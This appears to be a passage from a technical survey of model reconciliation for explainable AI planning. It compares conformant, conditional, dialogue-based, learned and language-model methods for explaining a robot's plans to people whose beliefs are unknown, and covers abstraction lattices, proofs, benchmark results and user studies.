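The longest conformant explanations had six updates. Logistics problems needed 5.0 on average, Blocksworld problems 3.7 and Rover problems 2.5.

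The average conformant explanation contained 3.7 updates, of which 2.0 corrected errors that the robot knew about and 1.7 concerned doubtful conditions. According to the article, the three doubtful conditions came from what was left of the listener's model, so she was right about all of them. The 2.0 corrections would then have been enough for her. On this reading, the robot's uncertainty about her beliefs made the explanations at least 1.8 times as long as necessary.

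The shortest explanations for known models in Sreedharan and Bercher's 100 problems also averaged about 2.0 updates. The comparison is loose because the models in those problems differed only in the initial state and two of the four domains were different.

The figure of 1.7 superfluous updates is also a high estimate, because the listener was right about every doubtful point. A listener who was wrong about some of those points would have learned something from the updates about them.

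### What asking saved

Asking questions shortened the explanations on average but made most of the conversations longer. With the conditional method, the robot gave an average of 0.8 fewer updates than with the conformant one, but it asked an average of 1.6 questions. Counting both questions and updates, the conversation was longer than the conformant explanation in 19 problems, equally long in seven and shorter in four. In ten problems, the robot asked one to three questions and then gave just as many updates as the conformant explanation contained.

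Over the benchmark's thirty problems, the conditional method used 89 updates and 49 questions, while the conformant method used 112 updates. If answering a question takes q times as much effort as taking in an update, the conditional method takes less effort overall when 89 + 49q < 112, which means q must be below about 0.47.

Turning the doubtful updates in a finished conformant explanation into questions is a simpler method and might have taken fewer steps. If the listener was right about all three conditions, she would have answered each question by saying that she already knew. On average, she would have answered 1.7 questions and received 2.0 updates, for 3.7 steps instead of 4.6. A listener who was wrong more often would have needed extra updates after the questions.

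The discount may partly explain why the conditional search gave more updates than this. It rewards a policy for having one short branch, so the robot may give early updates to prepare for a convenient answer that it never gets.

The anytime method found conversations almost twenty times as fast as the conditional method, and they were about as long on average. Its conversations were shorter in 13 problems, longer in 11 and equally long in six. For these listeners, the conditional method's slower search shortened conversations very little, if at all.

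### Results that do not fit the definitions

In Rover problems 1 and 5, the conformant explanation has two updates, while the conditional method asked no questions and gave only one. This shouldn't happen, because a conditional explanation without questions is a list of updates that passes the two-model test, which makes it a conformant explanation. The conformant search is supposed to return the shortest such explanation, so it should have found that single update.

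The same two results appear in the 2018 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues, whose fifteen problems seem to be the first five in each domain of the later benchmark. If the conformant search penalized updates about doubtful conditions more heavily, that could explain problem 1, where both of its updates concern known errors. It couldn't explain problem 5, where one of the two updates concerns a doubtful condition and a single update would have had a lower total penalty however heavily such updates were penalized.

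The results for two more problems are suspicious if the listener was right about every doubtful condition. In that case, her conversation can't be shorter than the shortest conformant explanation, because replacing each question with an update would give a conformant explanation of the same length. But it took four steps instead of five in Blocksworld problem 7, and three instead of five in Logistics problem 7. Either she was wrong about some of the doubtful conditions, or the conformant search missed a shorter explanation.

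There is also an anytime explanation with nine updates in Blocksworld problem 4, although at most eight are possible with five errors and three doubts. None of this changes the averages much. Shortening the conformant explanations in the four problems above to match the conversations would lower the conformant average from 3.7 to 3.6, and leaving out the nine-update explanation would lower the anytime total from 4.7 to 4.6.

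### Charging more for doubtful updates

A robot that can't ask questions can still avoid some superfluous updates if the conformant search penalizes updates about doubtful conditions more heavily, as Sreedharan and colleagues suggest. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an update about a known error and w for an update about a doubtful condition. The search then minimizes the total penalty instead of the number of updates. If w is greater than the number of known errors, d, the search uses as few updates about doubtful conditions as possible, because correcting every known error adds a smaller penalty than one more of those updates.

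For example, suppose the robot takes a long route because two shortcuts are closed. Both lead through the same gate, which is shut, and the robot doesn't know whether the commander knows this. Each shortcut also has its own closed door, and the robot knows that she thinks both doors are open. The robot can rule out both shortcuts with one update about the gate or two about the doors. It mentions the gate when update costs are equal and the doors when w is above 2.

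This isn't obviously an improvement. If the commander already knows the gate is shut, she never expected either shortcut and needs no explanation. The higher cost replaces the update about the gate, which repeats something she knows, with two updates about the doors, which are new to her but make no difference to how she sees the plan.

A moderate value of w is probably better than a very high one. Suppose each update carries a penalty of 1, plus an annoyance penalty a if the commander already knows the fact. If she knows it with probability q, the expected penalty is 1 + qa. In the search-and-rescue example, she knows with probability 0.9 that clearing a passage requires hands, and with probability 0.2 that the robot can't use its hands. With a = 1, the expected penalties for these two updates are 1.9 and 1.2. If the robot could choose between one doubtful update and two updates about known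 errors, these penalties would favour the doubtful one.

Penalizing superfluous updates can't eliminate them when every conformant explanation needs at least one. In the search-and-rescue example, where all four points are doubtful, raising their penalties by the same factor doesn't change which explanation is chosen.

It also fails when the plan depends on a doubtful fact. If the robot's route goes through a corridor that the commander may think is blocked, the robot has to tell her that the corridor is clear, because correcting her other mistakes won't make the route look passable.

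On the benchmark, 26 of the 30 conformant explanations contained at least one update about a doubtful condition. The researchers don't report how many of these updates a higher penalty would have removed. When a higher penalty doesn't remove them, the robot has to ask the person, accept lower robustness or risk repeating something the person already knows.

### What people make of longer explanations

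All the lengths above come from simulated listeners. The 2021 user studies, which left out conformant explanations, didn't test conditional ones either.

One of these studies comes close to addressing length. Twenty-seven people looked at a map that might be wrong and earned points for judging whether the robot's route was the best one. If they asked for an explanation, the robot gave them a minimally complete explanation, a list of every difference between their map and the robot's, or a list of only the differences relevant to the plan. Most of those who asked judged the route correctly, whichever kind they received.

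Each person saw a mixture of these explanations and filled in one questionnaire at the end, so the answers don't show whether the shorter ones were easier to follow. The study also couldn't test superfluous updates, because every fact on the full list corrected the person's map, even the facts that were irrelevant to the route.

The participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was the best on their own map. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which deducted 20 points for a wrong judgement and only 5 for an explanation. The result still suggests that people with something at stake may want confirmation even when, in theory, they need no explanation, and a superfluous update could provide it.

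Research on other kinds of explanation mostly favours brevity. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) studied programs that settle a schedule among several agents and justify it by citing some of the agents' preferences. Half of the 130 participants compared an explanation citing two preferences with one citing three, and the other half compared two with four. Both groups tended to prefer the shorter explanation, the second group much more strongly. The difference between two and four preferences is close to the gap between 2.0 and 3.7 updates on the planning benchmark. However, the participants saw both explanations side by side, whereas a commander hears only one.

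*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people, published in 2018. Longer explanations, and ones that repeated the same variables, made people slower and less satisfied. Repeating a variable and telling someone a fact they already know both give the person more to read for little new information, although they aren't the same thing.

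People sometimes prefer more detailed explanations. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three styles of explanation. Participants rated the style with richer and more actionable information as more complete than one of the alternatives, and as more useful and satisfying than the other. These differences were only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046), and the advantage on two ratings of trust was no longer significant. The added detail was also meant to be informative, unlike superfluous updates.

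Redundancy itself has had less attention. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people rated six kinds of explanation for a robot's unexpected actions. The kind that gave the key facts about the situation and then added a redundant action scored 4.06 out of 5 for usefulness. An explanation can therefore be useful despite redundant content, but this score alone doesn't show how much the addition helped or hurt.

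There are also good reasons to say more than the minimum. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) discusses a man who knows that one or both of two roommates took his milk and asks a third why it is gone. If both took it, naming one is enough to explain the missing milk, but naming both tells him more. Similarly, an update that the plan doesn't strictly need may help the commander direct other teams in the same building.

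Sreedharan and colleagues call the number of updates a first approximation to how hard an explanation is to understand, and they note in their 2018 paper that better measures of mental effort could replace it. They also mention an earlier study in which people interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer ones about the effects of actions. Two explanations with three updates each may therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to understand.

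The effort also depends on when the person last heard the fact. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) uses a language model to shorten a kitchen robot's explanations according to what the user already knows. The prompt includes instructions to refer back to related knowledge, and to mention when the robot explained it if more than several weeks have passed. The evaluation used synthetic data, so it doesn't show whether users welcome these reminders. A planning model records only whether the commander believes a fact, but a fact she learned months ago may be worth repeating even if the update is superfluous in the model.

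## When the possible models cannot be listed

Even a conformant explanation can fail if the designer has forgotten one of the commander's possible beliefs. The calculated robustness will still be 1, so it won't show that a belief is missing.

### One belief that nobody listed

In the small building without the locked doors, the robot goes south in three moves because rubble blocks the way to the target from both the north room and the middle room. The robot doesn't know which of the two piles, if any, the commander has heard about, and it assumes she is right about everything else. That gives four possible models and a conformant explanation with two updates, one for each pile.

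The real commander knows about the rubble beyond the middle room but not about the rubble in the north. A rescuer has also told her, wrongly, that the southern corridor is flooded. Before the explanation, she expects the robot to go north. The explanation rules out that route too, so she now thinks all three are closed, although the robot had calculated that the explanation couldn't fail.

Asking her about the doubtful conditions doesn't help. She would answer that the north is clear and the middle is blocked, which is one of the four possible models. Any other answers would fit one of the four as well, so a conditional explanation could run to its end without the flood coming up. The signs have to come from elsewhere:

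- She still objects after a conformant explanation.
- She expects a plan that isn't optimal in any of the possible models, or she thinks there is no plan at all.
- She contradicts something the robot took for granted.
- She mentions an object or action for which the robot has no name.
- The robot uses a list of models with linked beliefs, and her answers fit none of them. For example, she has two corridors wrong when every known map has either none or four wrong.

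She may object because she misheard or planned badly, so an objection doesn't prove that her model is missing from the robot's list. The robot can narrow down the cause by asking which step fails. After a conformant explanation, every step of the plan works in every model the robot considers possible. If she says a step can't be done and gives a reason, she has either misunderstood an update or holds a belief that nobody listed.

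The designer could try to prevent such gaps by marking every condition as possible, but Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that such a general model would produce concise explanations. In the two-model test, the most relaxed model would have no goal, so the best plan would be to do nothing. In the least relaxed model, every action would require every fact. The robot would therefore have to start by telling the commander what the goal is, then deny a long list of absurd preconditions, such as needing the northern passage to be clear in order to move south.

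### Letting the person say what is wrong

The robot can also let the person test the plan herself, which requires no set of possible models. Ho and Tran (2022) describe a dialogue for doing this in *On Model Reconciliation*. They write both models in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver can find optimal plans. The robot doesn't know the person's model, but the two share names for facts and actions, understand each other perfectly and tell the truth.

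In each round, the robot sends a proposal, consisting of its plan and a set of updates. The person gives one of four responses:

- With these updates, the plan is optimal.
- Some of the updates are superfluous, namely these.
- The plan can't be carried out, because this condition fails at this step.
- There is a shorter plan, namely this one.

The robot first sends its plan with no updates. If the person says that some updates are superfluous, the robot never proposes them again. If she reports a failed condition, it looks for updates that would repair the plan in her model, such as an effect she doesn't know about or a precondition she has imagined. If she offers a shorter plan, the robot runs that plan in its own model, finds out why it fails, and looks for updates that would make her see the same failure. It puts the new combinations of updates in a queue and sends the smallest one next.

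With the commander who believes in the flood, the exchange could go like this:

1. The robot proposes the southern route.
2. She replies that the southern corridor isn't clear.
3. The robot tells her that it is.
4. She replies that going north takes only two moves.
5. The robot adds that rubble blocks the way from the north room to the target.
6. She accepts the plan.

Two updates are enough, and nobody had to think of the flood beforehand. At step 5, however, the robot can't tell whether she thinks the passage is clear or thinks the robot can drive through rubble. It might first tell her that it needs a clear passage to move, and she would reply that she already knew that.

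In the paper's example, block a is on top of block b, and the goal is to have b on top of a. The person doesn't know three preconditions, so she thinks the robot can stack b on a immediately. The robot tells her that it must be holding b first. She then suggests picking up b and stacking it, and the robot tells her that nothing may be on top of b when it picks it up. She now accepts the four-step plan, but she still doesn't know that the robot can lift one block off another only if the first block is on top of the second. This error doesn't affect the plan, so it never comes up. It could lead her to a wrong plan in a later task, and the robot would notice it then.

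If the person accepts and has checked the plan correctly, the plan is optimal in her updated model. Ho and Tran also claim that the agreed explanation is minimal, because the robot tries smaller proposals first. They don't fully prove that the robot will always reach an acceptable proposal, but they list observations from which they expect a proof to follow.

The claim about minimality may not hold for real people. The formal definition tests each proposal against the person's starting model, as if she had forgotten the earlier proposals. But if the robot abandons one set of updates and tries another, a real commander will remember both. Her model then contains extra true facts, which can invalidate an explanation.

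The experiments used a second program in place of a person, on twelve problems with six kinds of difference between the models. The dialogues took one to seven rounds, apparently not counting the opening proposal, and produced explanations of 2 to 41 updates. The explanation with 41 updates took only three rounds, so a short dialogue can still give the person a lot to take in.

Run times ranged from 2 to 4,124 seconds. In the longest run, all but 4 seconds were spent on planning, part of which a real person would have to do in her head. Ho and Tran's system was slower overall than methods that know the person's model, as they say, but their table shows it was faster than the 2017 search by Chakraborti and colleagues in 16 of 48 comparisons, mostly where the models differed a lot. The responses probably help by pointing to particular errors, which the older search has to look for.

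### Learning which statements work

A commander who is directing other teams can't find a failing precondition for the robot, but earlier users' reactions may show what puzzles people like her. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* uses these reactions to learn which statements make behaviour acceptable, without specifying what anyone believes.

The method applies to Markov decision processes, planning models in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The designer prepares a list of statements about the robot's task. People read some of them, watch the robot, and mark each step as making sense or not. A program then learns a function L(step, m), which predicts whether a person who has heard the set of statements m will accept the step (1) or not (0). To explain a sequence of steps, the robot chooses the set m that minimizes

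C(m) + α · Σ (1 − L(step, m)),

where C(m) is the cost of the statements and α is the penalty for each step that still looks odd. If three steps look odd, α is 1 and a statement with a cost of 2 would account for all of them, the robot should make the statement. With seven statements there are only 128 sets to compare, and none of the comparisons requires solving a planning problem.

The researchers tried this on a warehouse robot that took fragile boxes to an inspection station before delivering them. They recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave them the same background facts, and showed each person eight runs, adding one of seven statements to each run after the first. They discarded the answers of the seven people who found nothing odd in the first run. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers scored 0.935 in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly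 trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest.

The tree predicted that telling people only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station would justify the detour, because they could infer that this box was fragile. The learned explanation was therefore shorter than a minimally complete one, which would have included that fact. The tree also predicted that people would accept the robot's occasional slips without any explanation, and most of those who saw a slip before hearing about slipping did.

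The score of 0.935 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the steps people accepted. If they accepted nine in ten, a program that always predicted acceptance would score 0.9. The paper also doesn't report whether any person's answers appear in both the training and test data, so the score may not show how well the tree predicts a new person's reactions. Everyone began with the same facts, so the study tested whether similar people react consistently, not whether the method works for people with different beliefs.

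The method could handle the flood if earlier commanders had heard the same rumour. The program would learn that people object to the southern route and that telling them the corridor is dry satisfies them. It wouldn't need a model of their reasons. But someone must have put that statement on the list, so the designer now has to list useful statements instead of possible beliefs. The researchers also point out that nothing in the method requires the statements to be true. A designer has to add that requirement separately, or the program may learn that a false statement works best.

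A robot can also learn from the person it is interacting with. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, 184 people argued with an assistant about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. They rated their confidence in its arguments and ranked four possible views of the venue. The assistant used these answers to learn how each person's stated confidence related to probability. It predicted a person's fourth-round ranking significantly better after three rounds than after one or two. But the four views were specified in advance, so the assistant could not have represented someone who held a different view.

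### Guessing with a language model

Language models seem well suited to explaining things to an unknown listener, because the person can object in her own words. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a wheelchair-mounted robot arm answers questions such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model picks out the object and the action, then checks the robot's records to see, in order, whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether it can do the action after all, whether it can currently see the object, and whether a precondition is missing. The first mismatch becomes the explanation. The robot therefore needs to model only the expectation that her question reveals, rather than everything she believes.

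The researchers collected 40 test situations and ran each three times.

| Task | Situations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot hasn't detected an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining that a precondition is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggesting how to recover | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the errors about preconditions came from obscure names in the robot's records. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy to 92.4 per cent. One author and a language model judged the answers and mostly agreed, but the same model had also produced the answers. The paper reports no user study, and the method doesn't yet explain why one plan is better than another.

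The person can also correct the robot. If it can't open a microwave because its records list the door as already open, she can tell it that the door is closed, and it updates its records. This is useful when the robot's camera has missed something. It would be dangerous with our commander, who could wrongly get the robot to record the southern corridor as flooded.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose having a language model decide whether the robot or the person lacks a fact, and which fact is missing. The person then restates what the robot has told her, which could catch a misunderstanding early. The workshop paper describes a planned study about hosting a dinner party but reports no results. The robot and the person would both start with correct but incomplete information, so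 the study wouldn't test a false belief like the one about the flood.

Even a correct guess about a person's belief may not be enough, because the robot must also predict how the person will judge a plan. In short-story tests reported in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), the model Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 per cent. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. The three models in the study were fairly small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. *CoMMET* (2026), a set of psychological tests for models that handle both images and text, also finds that success on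 simple tasks doesn't mean a model consistently understands what people believe.

A sensible design would probably use the language model to translate the commander's objection into a belief, and an ordinary planner to work out which plan she expects. No published study seems to have tested with real listeners whether a language model can guess an unknown person's beliefs well enough to choose the right explanation of a plan.

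### What each method demands

| Method | Needed beforehand | Asked of the person | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant explanation | a set that contains her model | to listen | the plan is optimal in her model |
| Dialogue of proposals and responses | shared names for facts and actions | to plan, and to report what fails | the plan is optimal in her model, if she checked correctly |
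| Learned reactions | reactions from similar people and a list of statements | to listen | she will probably accept the plan |
| Language model | robot records with readable names | to ask or object in her own words | an answer to her question, with no guarantee about the plan |

The dialogue preserves the most of the original guarantee but requires the most patience from the person. A robot can reduce the patience needed by giving the conformant explanation first and starting a dialogue only if the person objects. The commander who believes in the flood would then hear three updates, one of them superfluous, and reply twice, whereas the dialogue alone would give her two updates and require three replies. A commander whose model was already in the set would hear the conformant explanation and never have to report a fault.

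## Explaining to someone of unknown expertise

When a person asks why the robot didn't do something else, the robot can often infer from her suggestion what she has overlooked. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) built a method on this idea in *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations*. They assume that the person holds a simplified version of the robot's model and that the robot doesn't know which one. A journal version, *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021), extends the method and adds a study with people.

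Most users will know less about the robot than its designers do. According to Srivastava's project slides, *EAGER*, less than 2 per cent of the workforce has a college degree in robotics or AI.

### Leaving facts out of a model

A state abstraction simplifies a planning model by leaving out a set of its facts, P. The simplified model has the facts F \ P, the initial state I \ P and the goal G \ P, and each action a keeps only pre(a) \ P, adds(a) \ P and dels(a) \ P. For example, a person whose model leaves out the battery doesn't think that any action needs, uses or restores charge.

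An annotated model marks individual conditions as uncertain, such as one precondition of one action, whereas an abstraction removes a fact from the initial state, the goal and every action at once.

The designer lists the facts that a user might leave out. Removing any subset of these facts from the robot's full model gives one model, so n facts give 2ⁿ models. The abstraction lattice arranges them with the full model at the bottom and the simplest at the top, and each line upwards removes one fact. Unlike a single scale from novice to expert, the lattice can include two models where neither is a simplification of the other. For example, an electrician may know about the battery but not about sample storage, and a geologist the reverse.

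### A foil that fails stays failed

The method works only if a foil that fails in a simpler model also fails in every more detailed one. Equivalently, a plan that works in a detailed model must also work in every simplification of it, which is easier to prove. *Computing Minimal Unsolvable and Maximal Solvable Abstractions of Planning Problems* (Welt, Santos Teixeira and Glimm, 2023) gives a short proof.

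As in the proof of the two-model test, the same plan runs in both models. If s is the state in the detailed model, the state in the simpler one is always s \ P. This holds at the start, because the simpler model begins in I \ P, and it still holds after each action a, because

((s \ P) \ (dels(a) \ P)) ∪ (adds(a) \ P) = ((s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a)) \ P.

The simpler model also drops P from every precondition and from the goal, so whenever s satisfies a precondition or the goal, s \ P satisfies the simpler model's version of it. The plan therefore works in the simpler model.

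Actions that require a fact to be false can break the two-model test for conformant explanations, but they cause no problems here because leaving out the fact also removes the requirement.

The proof assumes that a plan fails as soon as one of its actions is impossible. In the 2018 paper, an impossible action instead had no effect. Under that rule, a step that did nothing in the detailed model might take effect in the simpler one and undo part of the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues avoided this problem by making some effects in the simpler model uncertain. The journal version adopts the stricter rule.

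### The rover and the sandstorm

In the papers' main example, a rover on Mars could observe a sandstorm from a vantage point but proposes to go back to its base first. The mission-control operator asks why it doesn't go straight there. A small version of the problem has these actions:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | rover at the starting place | rover at the new place | rover at the starting place |
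| Recharge at base | rover at base | battery above 75% | |
| Charge from solar panels | panels on | battery above 75% | |
| Empty the store at base | rover at base | store empty | |
| Collect dust at the vantage point | rover there, battery above 75%, store empty | dust collected | battery above 75%, store empty |

The battery is low, the panels are off and the store is empty. The rover's plan is to drive to the base, recharge, drive to the vantage point and collect dust. The operator may be leaving out any combination of the battery, the panels and the store, or none of them, so there are eight possible models. The table shows which models are compatible with each of two foils she might propose.

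| Facts in the operator's model | Drive straight there and collect dust | Charge from the panels, drive there and collect dust |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | works | works |
| store | works | works |
| panels | works | fails |
| panels, store | works | fails |
| battery | fails | works |
| battery, store | fails | works |
| battery, panels | fails | fails |
| battery, panels, store | fails | fails |

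She proposes driving straight there. If her model were one of the four that include the battery, she could see that this fails, so the rover rules those out. It then takes the simplest remaining model, which has none of the three facts, and looks for the smallest set of facts that defeats the foil when added. Adding the store doesn't defeat it because the store is empty, and adding the panels doesn't because the foil doesn't use them. Adding the battery does. By the property proved above, the foil then also fails in the other three remaining models once they include the battery, so the rover needn't find out which of the four is hers.

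The rover tells her that the battery is below 75 per cent, that collecting dust needs and uses up that charge, and that the base or the solar panels can restore it. This explanation adds one fact to her model but takes four updates, because the battery appears in four places in the actions. The low level needs no update of its own, because a planning model assumes a fact is false unless it is listed as true.

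Now that she knows about charging, she might ask why the rover doesn't use its panels. The rover replies that the panels have to be on for it to charge from them, which takes one more update. An engineer who had asked about the panels at the start would have heard only this reply. The rover can answer both of them without finding out whether either knows about the store.

The method draws only limited conclusions from a foil. Someone who suggests charging the battery first almost certainly knows that the battery matters, but the rover keeps the models without the battery, because the suggested plan still works in them, with charging as a pointless step. Keeping those models doesn't change the explanation in this example.

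### Why uncertainty doesn't make the explanation longer

A conformant explanation usually contains some updates that the listener doesn't need. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen under the abstraction assumption, because the least demanding explanation for the simplest remaining models is also the least demanding for the person's actual model.

Each fact either defeats a foil by itself or doesn't help defeat it. A foil fails if some action needs a fact that is false at that moment, or if a goal fact is false at the end. For example, whether a battery is charged at a given step depends only on its starting level and the earlier steps that charge or drain it. Adding other facts to the model doesn't change this. Each foil therefore has a fixed list of facts that defeat it, and an explanation works if it includes at least one fact from every foil's list.

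The operator's model can't contain any fact on these lists, or she would have seen that her foil fails. The easiest explanation to give is therefore the same whichever model she holds, and every fact in it is new to her. The explanation also stays valid as she learns more, because no further true fact can make a defeated foil work again.

These guarantees cover only the foils she raises. A minimally complete explanation has to rule out every rival plan, including ones she would never think of. Here the rover may have to answer several questions in turn, as it did with the panels.

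### Finding the smallest set

If there is only one foil, the program can pick the fact on its list that takes the least effort to explain. With several foils, it has to solve the set cover problem, which means covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The foils are the items, and each fact is a set containing the foils it defeats.

Deciding whether some explanation has at most a given number of facts is NP-complete. Sreedharan and colleagues show that it is hard by turning any set cover problem into an explanation problem, with one foil for each item and one fact for each set. A program that could always find the smallest explanation quickly could then solve every set cover problem quickly. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed explanation just by running the foils. Ordinary model reconciliation is harder because it has no list of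 foils to check.

The hardness is less of a problem in practice because people rarely propose many alternatives, or foils. After finding which facts rule out which foils, the program can compute the least it must explain to rule out each subset of the foils, working up from small subsets to large ones. Four foils have only 16 subsets.

The papers also describe a greedy algorithm:

1. Find the simplest models in which all the foils work.
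2. For each fact, find the foils it defeats.
3. Choose the fact with the lowest cost for each foil it newly defeats, where the cost is the number of updates.
4. Repeat step 3 until no foil remains.

The algorithm can choose more updates than it needs. Suppose the rover's store is full at the start and the operator proposes both foils at once. Explaining the store takes three updates and defeats both foils, which is 1.5 updates per foil. Explaining the panels takes one update and defeats one foil, so the algorithm picks the panels first. It must still defeat the direct route, which takes three updates about the store or four about the battery, so it adds the store. The operator hears four updates when the three about the store would have been enough.

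For set cover, the standard guarantee is that the greedy solution's cost is at most 1 + ½ + … + 1/k times the lowest possible cost, where k is the largest number of foils that one fact can defeat. With k = 2, the bound is 1.5, and the ratio in the example is 1.33. Both papers print the factor as ln k, which can't be right. When each fact defeats only one foil, k is 1 and ln k is 0, so the explanation would have to cost nothing.

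### Results on benchmark problems

The researchers tested the method on thirty problems in each of five standard planning domains. For each problem they randomly chose half of the predicates, which are templates for facts such as "block x is on block y", as the ones a user might be missing. They created the foils by picking random models from the lattice and planning in them. The table gives averages for four foils per problem.

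| Domain | Predicates possibly missing | Updates to explain them all | Optimal updates | Optimal time (s) | Greedy updates | Greedy time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 7 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| Rover | 12 | 192.8 | 10.9 | 203.8 | 11.4 | 49.3 |
| Satellite | 4 | 62.7 | 43.3 | 18.7 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| Woodworking | 7 | 154.0 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 12.1 |
| Sokoban | 3 | 220.7 | 136.4 | 8.8 | 141.9 | 5.2 |

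The greedy algorithm took 40 to 76 per cent less time than the optimal search, and its explanations had 1 to 7 per cent more updates. With a single foil it was slower than the optimal search in three of the five domains, because it first has to work out which foils each predicate defeats. A third method, which used the greedy result to guide a best-first search, found explanations of practically the same length as the optimal ones in 5 to 34 per cent less time.

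The explanations introduced exactly one predicate for a single foil, as the theory predicts, and about two for four foils. They could still contain many updates. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, introducing one predicate took 51 updates on average. In the researchers' much shorter sample explanation, a user thinks a rover can send back a soil analysis without having taken a sample. The program corrects this with two updates, while explaining everything she might be missing would have taken 55.

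All the foils came from models in the lattice, so every simulated user fitted the assumption. The results measure the method's speed and the length of its explanations, but not how many real people it would suit.

### A study with people

In the journal version, Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether simplified explanations are easier to use. Twenty-eight students had five minutes to play a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. They knew the names of the actions but not what the actions did. Whenever a player tried something impossible, the program explained why.

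Half of the players saw the full state and the complete model each time. The other half saw a simplified model built around one of the failed preconditions, and each new failure added more detail.

| Average per group | Full model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, in seconds | 200.9 | 163.5 |
| Overall workload score | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Mental demand, part of the workload score | 2.9 | 1.4 |

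The researchers call the difference in mental demand particularly significant, but they report neither a statistical test nor how much the scores varied within each group. With fourteen people in each group, the difference in finishing time could be due to chance. Everyone was new to the game, so the study supports giving beginners less detail but doesn't test whether the program can recognise a person's expertise and adjust to it. The program also picked one of the failed preconditions at random instead of searching the lattice.

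### Ordering the concepts, and foils that cost more

Sometimes the designer knows which concepts a user will find easy. In the journal version's example, a robot puts away groceries. The user can easily understand that medicine belongs in the medicine cabinet, but needs some knowledge of robotics to understand the limits on how the arm can grasp an object. The designer can leave out of the lattice any model that includes the grasping limits but not the storage rules. The program then adds a penalty for mentioning a harder concept before the easier ones. The designer has to specify this lattice in full, and the search becomes slower.

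A foil may also work but have a higher cost than the robot's plan. This matters when costs depend on the facts, as when a heavy block takes more effort to lift than a light one. The simplified model uses the lowest cost that the missing facts allow, so a plan's cost never falls as the person learns more. If the foil has a higher cost than the robot's plan in a simple model, it also has a higher cost in every more detailed one.

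However, facts can now rule out a foil together even when none does so alone. Suppose the robot's plan costs 10 and the foil seems to cost 6. Learning that a block is heavy adds 3 to the foil's cost, and learning that a stack is unsteady adds another 3. Either fact alone raises the cost only to 9, but together they raise it to 12. The greedy guarantee therefore no longer applies. The search still took under ten seconds on average on five problems in each of four domains.

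### Tasks that have no solution

The robot may also have to explain that it has no plan. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, adapted the lattice for this case. The robot relies on the user's belief that the task is possible, so it discards the models in which the task has no solution.

In their example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample and return to its starting point. One rock sample is at P4, in terrain too rough for the rover, but the operator's map doesn't show this. When the rover reports that the task is impossible, she asks why it doesn't collect the rock at P4 and the soil at P7. The program answers in three steps:

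1. It finds the cheapest set of facts that makes the task unsolvable in every remaining model. Here these are the facts about which paths the rover can cross.
2. It moves to a slightly simpler model, where the task still has a solution, and finds the landmarks, which are conditions that every solution must meet at some point.
3. It returns to the more detailed model and reports the first landmark that the rover can no longer reach, which is being at P4.

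The landmarks are still necessary in the detailed model, because any plan that worked there would also work in the simpler one. The program has to test them in order, since the rover might be able to reach each landmark separately but not all of them in sequence.

In principle, step 1 is the same covering problem as before, with every possible solution as a foil. There are too many solutions to list, so the program solves a planning problem for each set of facts it considers. On forty problems from eight domains, it always finished within the 100-minute limit, and the average time for each domain ranged from 8 seconds to 34 minutes. The explanations averaged 6 updates in a satellite domain, compared with 44 for the whole model, but they averaged 843 out of 881 in a purchasing domain, so simplification barely helped there.

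The same method handles vague suggestions. The operator named two samples but no route. The program treats her question as a restriction on the allowed plans, then explains why no plan can satisfy it. This suits the way people usually ask questions better than requiring a complete foil would.

In two online studies, people read a dialogue about delivering a package and chose the explanation they preferred. In the first, 37 of 39 chose one that named an unreachable landmark over one that listed three failed plans. In the second, about three quarters of roughly 60 people wanted the landmark included, and 44 per cent wanted both the landmark and one example of a failed plan. Participants were judging somebody else's conversation, so their preferences don't show which explanation people understood best.

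An engineer who wrote the model needs a different answer, because a mistake in the model may be the only reason the task is unsolvable. Welt and colleagues look for minimal sets of facts that make the task unsolvable, and for "repairs", minimal sets whose removal makes it solvable. For the rover, removing the facts about crossable paths is a repair, so the engineer would know to check whether the map is right about P4. Every repair shares at least one fact with every minimal unsolvable set. Otherwise the repaired model would still contain that whole set, and the task would still be unsolvable. The paper gives algorithms but no experiments.

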